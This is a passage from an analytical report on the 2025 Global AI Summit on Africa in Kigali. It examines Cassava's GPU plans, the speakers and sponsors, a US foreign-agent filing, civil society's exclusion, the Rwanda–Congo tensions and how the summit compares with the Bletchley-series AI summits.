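Cassava has made uneven progress in the other four countries. In May 2026 Suleman called the 12,000 to 13,000 GPUs an "aspiration" and said the company would announce the exact sites later. In September, Cassava and Vodafone Egypt launched a service in Egypt that rents GPUs to government bodies and businesses (Whitehead, 2026, *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory*). Cassava does not appear to have announced an opening in Kenya, Morocco or Nigeria, and its second South African site, in Johannesburg, is still a proposal.

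Cassava has raised its goal to 40,000 GPUs by 2030. To pay for more chips, it is trying to raise up to $1 billion from investors in the Middle East and the United States, according to Popa (2026), in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI*, which cites Bloomberg. At $40,000 each, $1 billion would buy 25,000 GPUs, and Cassava also wants to spend some of the money on its networks. Even raising the full amount would therefore probably leave it well short of 40,000.

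Kgothatso Meka, the founder of Tiego Capital, thinks numbers like Cape Town's are too small to celebrate. In *Africa Is Not Ready for the AI Era*, Meka describes applause at a G20 event for Africa's rise from 80 to 2,000 GPUs, and calls the increase "a symbolic step, not a structural shift". India's national programme had grown to 38,000 GPUs, and Meta alone deployed about 350,000 in 2024. India is a more useful comparison than Meta, because its population is similar to Africa's and few African companies or universities need to train the largest models.

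Even so, Popa reported that Cassava's Cape Town site is already full, and an executive at a Cassava subsidiary told Bannier that the company's AI factories had reached capacity sooner than expected. This demand supports the Declaration's claim that Africa lacks computing power. But Cassava's sites are not evidence that the signatories have kept their promise to provide regional data centres with affordable access for universities and start-ups, because Cassava is a private company that announced its plan before the signatories met and needs customers who can pay.

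### A second summit

Rugege hoped that the delegates would have new infrastructure, new partnerships and larger businesses to report when they next met, according to The New Times. There is no firm evidence that the organisers have held or scheduled a second Global AI Summit on Africa, although African officials have since discussed AI at other meetings in Conakry, Addis Ababa and Nairobi. Without a second summit, the signatories have no set occasion to explain what has happened to the fund.

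## Who took part, who paid, and how other AI summits compare

Supporters described the Kigali summit as Africa setting its own terms on AI. The list of speakers offers one way to test this. Two days after the summit, a Washington firm filed a copy of C4IR Rwanda's event page with the US Department of Justice. The copy is incomplete, but it includes most of the first day's programme and names 47 people, including moderators and the master of ceremonies.

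| Employer | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| African national governments | 11 | Rwanda, Togo, Kenya, Nigeria |
| African companies | 7 | Cassava, Equity Group, minoHealth |
| Foreign companies and business groups | 7 | OpenAI, Google, Oracle, G42 |
| Foundations | 7 | Gates, Wellcome, Mastercard |
| International bodies | 5 | United Nations, World Economic Forum |
| Non-profits and research organisations | 5 | PATH, Brookings |
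| African intergovernmental bodies | 4 | African Union Commission, Smart Africa |
| French Senate | 1 | |

African governments, intergovernmental bodies and companies account for 22 of the 47 speakers, or just under half. Foreign companies and foundations account for 14, or 30%. The count is rough, because the copy has no programme for the second day and gives two more speakers only by job title. Employers are also a poor guide to nationality, since many Africans work for foreign companies and foundations. But the count would have to be far off for this to have been an event that outsiders staged in Africa. The main panel was made up of two African presidents, Kenya's prime cabinet secretary, the chair of the African Union Commission, the head of the International Telecommunication Union and Strive Masiyiwa of Cassava.

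The first day seems to have represented Rwanda more than the continent. Eight of the 11 national officials who spoke worked for Rwanda, including Crystal Rugege of C4IR Rwanda, and the other three each came from a different country. Any host fills many of the speaking places, and more foreign ministers may have spoken on the second day. But far more governments signed the Declaration than spoke in the opening sessions.

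### The funders on the programme

The Gates Foundation had three people on the first day's programme, more than any other outside organisation. One was Bill Gates, who spoke by video link, according to allAfrica. The programme also lists remarks by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, though it is unclear whether he delivered them.

The Gates Foundation also supported the Declaration, the summit's main document, and signed the agreement for Rwanda's AI Scaling Hub on the day governments adopted the text. Sugira (2025), in *Rwanda signs $7.5m deal with Gates Foundation to launch AI hub*, reported that the foundation was pledging "up to" $7.5 million and that the hub would be hosted by C4IR Rwanda, the summit's main organiser. This does not prove that the foundation shaped any of the seven commitments, and nobody has explained what its support for the Declaration consisted of. But an organiser in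 that position has little reason to scrutinise its funder.

The Mastercard Foundation supported a session called "AI for All: African Youth Voices Shaping the Future". The foundation's *Global AI Summit on Africa* describes the panel as youth-led, although the people it lists include Fred Swaniker of Sand Technologies, a Google manager and a Rwandan minister. Chinasa Okolo, the summit's most detailed critic, was also on the panel.

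The organisers sold sponsorship as well. C4IR Rwanda's *Partnership Proposal* offered four levels, at $40,000, $150,000, $300,000 and more than $600,000, and the higher levels came with speaking roles. The top three levels were limited to seven partners in total, and filling them would have raised at least $2.25 million. Sponsors could also get badges for their clients, while other people could attend only by invitation.

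These were asking prices, and C4IR Rwanda does not appear to have published what each partner paid, so it is impossible to tell whether any of the 47 speakers got their place through a payment. Trade conferences commonly sell speaking slots, but the practice is harder to defend at a meeting where governments adopt a common policy. A public list of payments would have removed much of the doubt.

### What the US filing shows

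The firm Yorktown Solutions filed the event page with the US Department of Justice under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who promote foreign interests in the United States to register and file copies of the material they distribute. It labelled the page as distributed on behalf of the Rwanda Development Board, the government's investment agency. It filed Sugira's article and the press release about the Gates agreement in the same way.

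Yorktown Solutions' *Supplemental Statement* (2026) describes the firm's work for the board as advice, outreach to American officials, companies and media, and events to attract American investment to Rwanda. The statement covers June to November 2025, after the summit, but the label on the event page shows that the firm was already distributing material for the board in April. Rwanda's government was evidently using the summit to promote the country to Americans.

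The filing means that readers should treat the page as publicity. The page's list of speakers is probably reliable because so many people could have contradicted it, but its description of the summit as "a resounding success" deserves less trust. The filing is not evidence that Yorktown organised the summit, chose its speakers or wrote the Declaration, and it does not suggest wrongdoing, since the law requires it.

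### Whether Africa should want this money

The main argument for foreign money is that African governments do not have enough of their own. Munga (2026), in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*, cites an African Development Bank estimate that the continent falls $68 billion to $100 billion short of the infrastructure finance it needs each year. The full $60 billion fund would not cover one year's shortfall.

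Darlington Akogo told African Business that the venture capitalists he met in Kigali were looking for deals, but that the high cost of running AI in Africa sometimes deterred them. Foundations can pay for projects that such investors avoid.

Critics object that many of those offering help also have something to sell or gain. Okolo told the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, that companies such as Meta had helped draft national AI strategies in countries including Nigeria and had pushed for weaker data privacy rules. She also warned that contracts may give companies access to sensitive data through clauses that officials lack the expertise to understand. The essayist at Africa Is a Country wrote that many critics see the growing role of Western investors as "digital colonialism".

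Both sides have a point about Google's promise in Kigali to build data sets in African languages, because better data sets would help a nurse who speaks Kinyarwanda and also help Google win customers. Chenayi Mutambasere, an economist at the Africa Centre for Economic Justice, welcomed the promise in African Business because AI models trained on little African data often work badly for Africans. But she wanted governments to treat data as "a vital economic asset" and feared that without proper rules its value could be lost.

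A funder's interest in selling is therefore a reason to negotiate carefully, but not to refuse the money. However, the signatories left Kigali without the data framework they had promised, so each government still had to bargain alone with companies that understood the technology much better. The Africa AI Council could advise governments on contracts, but employees of Google and Microsoft sit on it.

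### Who could get in

According to C4IR Rwanda's *Global AI Summit on Africa*, participants needed an invitation, had to register by 3 March and arranged their own travel and accommodation. Invitations went beyond governments and companies, as Digital Watch's *Global AI Summit on Africa* listed civil society representatives among those expected. Rwanda also issued visas on arrival to citizens of every country, free for citizens of African Union states. This was an advantage over summits in Europe, where a visa can be a serious obstacle for African participants.

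On 31 March, three days before the opening, a group of researchers and campaigners held an online meeting, PAIRSx Africa, in response to the summit. According to Obia's *Pioneering new approaches to AI through participation*, the meeting's convener, Kiito Shilongo, pointed out that the summit was invitation-only and aimed mainly at companies and regulators. Obia thought this could exclude civil society groups, researchers and ordinary users, and set a precedent for later African summits.

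One speaker, Kauna Malgwi of African Content Moderators, described the psychological harm to workers who screen disturbing material for technology companies. Malgwi wanted an end to the non-disclosure agreements that keep moderators silent, and a "no-human-was-harmed" test for AI developers. The official summit's theme was Africa's workforce, but nobody on the surviving list of first-day speakers represented a trade union or other workers' organisation. The five speakers from non-profits and research bodies were mostly from health organisations and research institutions.

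The webinar led to an open statement to the summit's organisers and co-chairs. CIPESA's *Making AI More Participatory and Inclusive for the Benefit of All Africans* (2025) lists the statement's three demands as decent AI jobs, meaningful public participation in AI governance, and resources for inclusive AI development. The statement had 25 signatories by August 2025, a small number for a continental campaign. The co-chairs do not appear to have answered publicly. The webinar's organisers held a second PAIRSx Africa in May 2026, according to the Social Science Research Council's *PAIRSx Africa 2026*.

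These critics did not want the summit to fail. Pollicy, a Ugandan group that works on data and digital rights, helped to write the statement, and one of its staff spoke at the webinar. Yet Pollicy's *Beyond the Global AI Summit on Africa* called the event a "much needed platform" and credited it with presenting Africa as an active force in technology. CIPESA also took part while asking for a larger role in decisions. African civil society was present in Kigali, but mostly in marginal roles.

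### The conflict with Congo

Okolo noticed that some of the usual funders of African AI were missing, particularly development agencies from Europe and North America. She also saw few African Union staff apart from the chair of its Commission and the commissioner for infrastructure. She linked both absences to Rwanda's conflict with the Democratic Republic of Congo, where Rwanda was backing the M23 rebels. This is one attendee's inference, and no delegate list has been published to check it against.

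The diplomatic record supports her on Europe. On 1 February 2025 the G7 foreign ministers condemned the rebels' offensive, in Global Affairs Canada's *G7 Foreign Ministers’ statement on the escalation of violence* (2025). The European Union summoned Rwanda's ambassador three weeks later, according to *Rwanda* (2025), a statement from its diplomatic service, the EEAS. The strongest evidence is the UK Government's *UK Statement on response to the situation in Eastern DRC* of 25 February, which said Britain would "cease high-level attendance at events hosted by the Government of Rwanda" and pause direct aid to that government. Rwanda's ICT ministry co-hosted the summit five weeks later.

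Britain's absence would have mattered because its foreign ministry funded African AI research in a group with the Gates Foundation and the American aid agency USAID. IDRC, Canada's development research agency, put the wider collaboration at C$130 million. However, the British statement does not mention the summit, and it would have allowed junior staff to attend. The Trump administration was dismantling USAID that spring, which is also a simpler explanation in the Americans' case.

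British and Canadian officials returned to Kigali in August 2025. IDRC's *Kigali roundtable spotlights responsible artificial intelligence for development partnerships* (2025) describes an event they co-hosted alongside the Deep Learning Indaba, a gathering of African AI researchers. A research community runs the Indaba, rather than Rwanda's government. This fits Okolo's explanation, though the diplomatic freeze may also have eased by then.

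Okolo's point about the African Union is weaker. The Union's two most relevant leaders came, as did the head of the continental free trade area, and the Union signed the Declaration. The small number of junior staff could just as easily be due to a limited travel budget. If she is right about the aid agencies, though, the conflict also kept public donors away, so foundations and companies made up a larger share of the funders in Kigali.

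### Kigali and the official summits

Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, call the New Delhi summit of February 2026 the first official AI summit in a Global Majority nation, meaning a country in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean or Oceania that has suffered economic and racial marginalisation. The Kigali summit took place ten months earlier, so their claim depends on reserving the word "official" for the Bletchley series. No African country has yet hosted a summit in that series.

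| Summit | Access | Attendance | Place of safety | Next summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Invitation | About 100 | Main subject | Seoul |
| Seoul, 2024 | Invitation | Leaders met online | Main subject, with innovation and inclusion | Paris |
| Paris, 2025 | Invitation | Over 1,000 | Reduced | New Delhi |
| Kigali, 2025 | Invitation | Over 2,000 | Minor | None known |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Open | 600,000 recorded | Reduced | Geneva |

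Being outside the series let African governments and organisations control the text in Kigali, whereas only three African states (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) signed the Bletchley declaration. The disadvantage was that neither the United States nor China signed the Kigali text, nor did any of the companies that build the most advanced models. In Seoul, 16 AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments.

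Kigali admitted people by invitation only, which was normal at the time. New Delhi was the first official summit to admit people without an invitation. Even there, Alanoca and Okolo report, civil society groups were shut out of the main discussions on the day the heads of the big technology companies attended. The only all-women panel, where speakers raised this exclusion, took place in a distant room in the last session of the last day. The summit's dates also clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. The PAIRSx critics in Africa made a complaint similar to one raised before Bletchley, when more than 100 organisations and campaigners said in an open letter that the British government was leaving out workers and affected communities.

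Company influence is also common to these events, and it may have been weaker in Kigali than at some others. According to Alanoca and Okolo, technology companies supplied almost half the speakers at the International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2025. African and foreign companies, including a bank and a consultancy, supplied 14 of the 47 speakers (about 30%) in Kigali's first-day programme. Adding the foundations raises the share to 45%, which is one reason to examine the influence of funders as well as companies.

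Kigali differed most from the early summits on safety. None of the Declaration's seven headings is about safety. Bletchley led to AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States, Japan and elsewhere, but no African country has one, according to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports that only 26.8% of the African states measured had taken any concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

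African countries also have reason to worry about AI safety, so it would be a mistake to excuse this by treating safety as a rich country's concern. Segun and colleagues describe faked audio in Kenya's 2022 election campaign and ChatGPT accounts used to influence Ghana's presidential election. Kagame also warned delegates in Kigali against letting AI too far into politics. Still, the Paris summit had turned from safety towards innovation two months earlier, and the New Delhi summit later continued in that direction, so Kigali was following a trend that richer countries had set.

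Other AI summits have made vague promises too. Okolo wrote that the signatories of earlier AI declarations, including Bletchley's, had been far from open about how they would carry out the declarations and what happened to the money attached. The official series does at least have a next host, so governments know when they can expect questions about their promises.

Summits outside that series can also have successors. Latin American and Caribbean ministers met in Santiago, Chile, in October 2023 to discuss AI ethics, and again in Montevideo a year later, according to Okolo and Raji. In August 2025 Okolo said that Kigali's organisers were preparing a second summit, but they do not appear to have announced a date.
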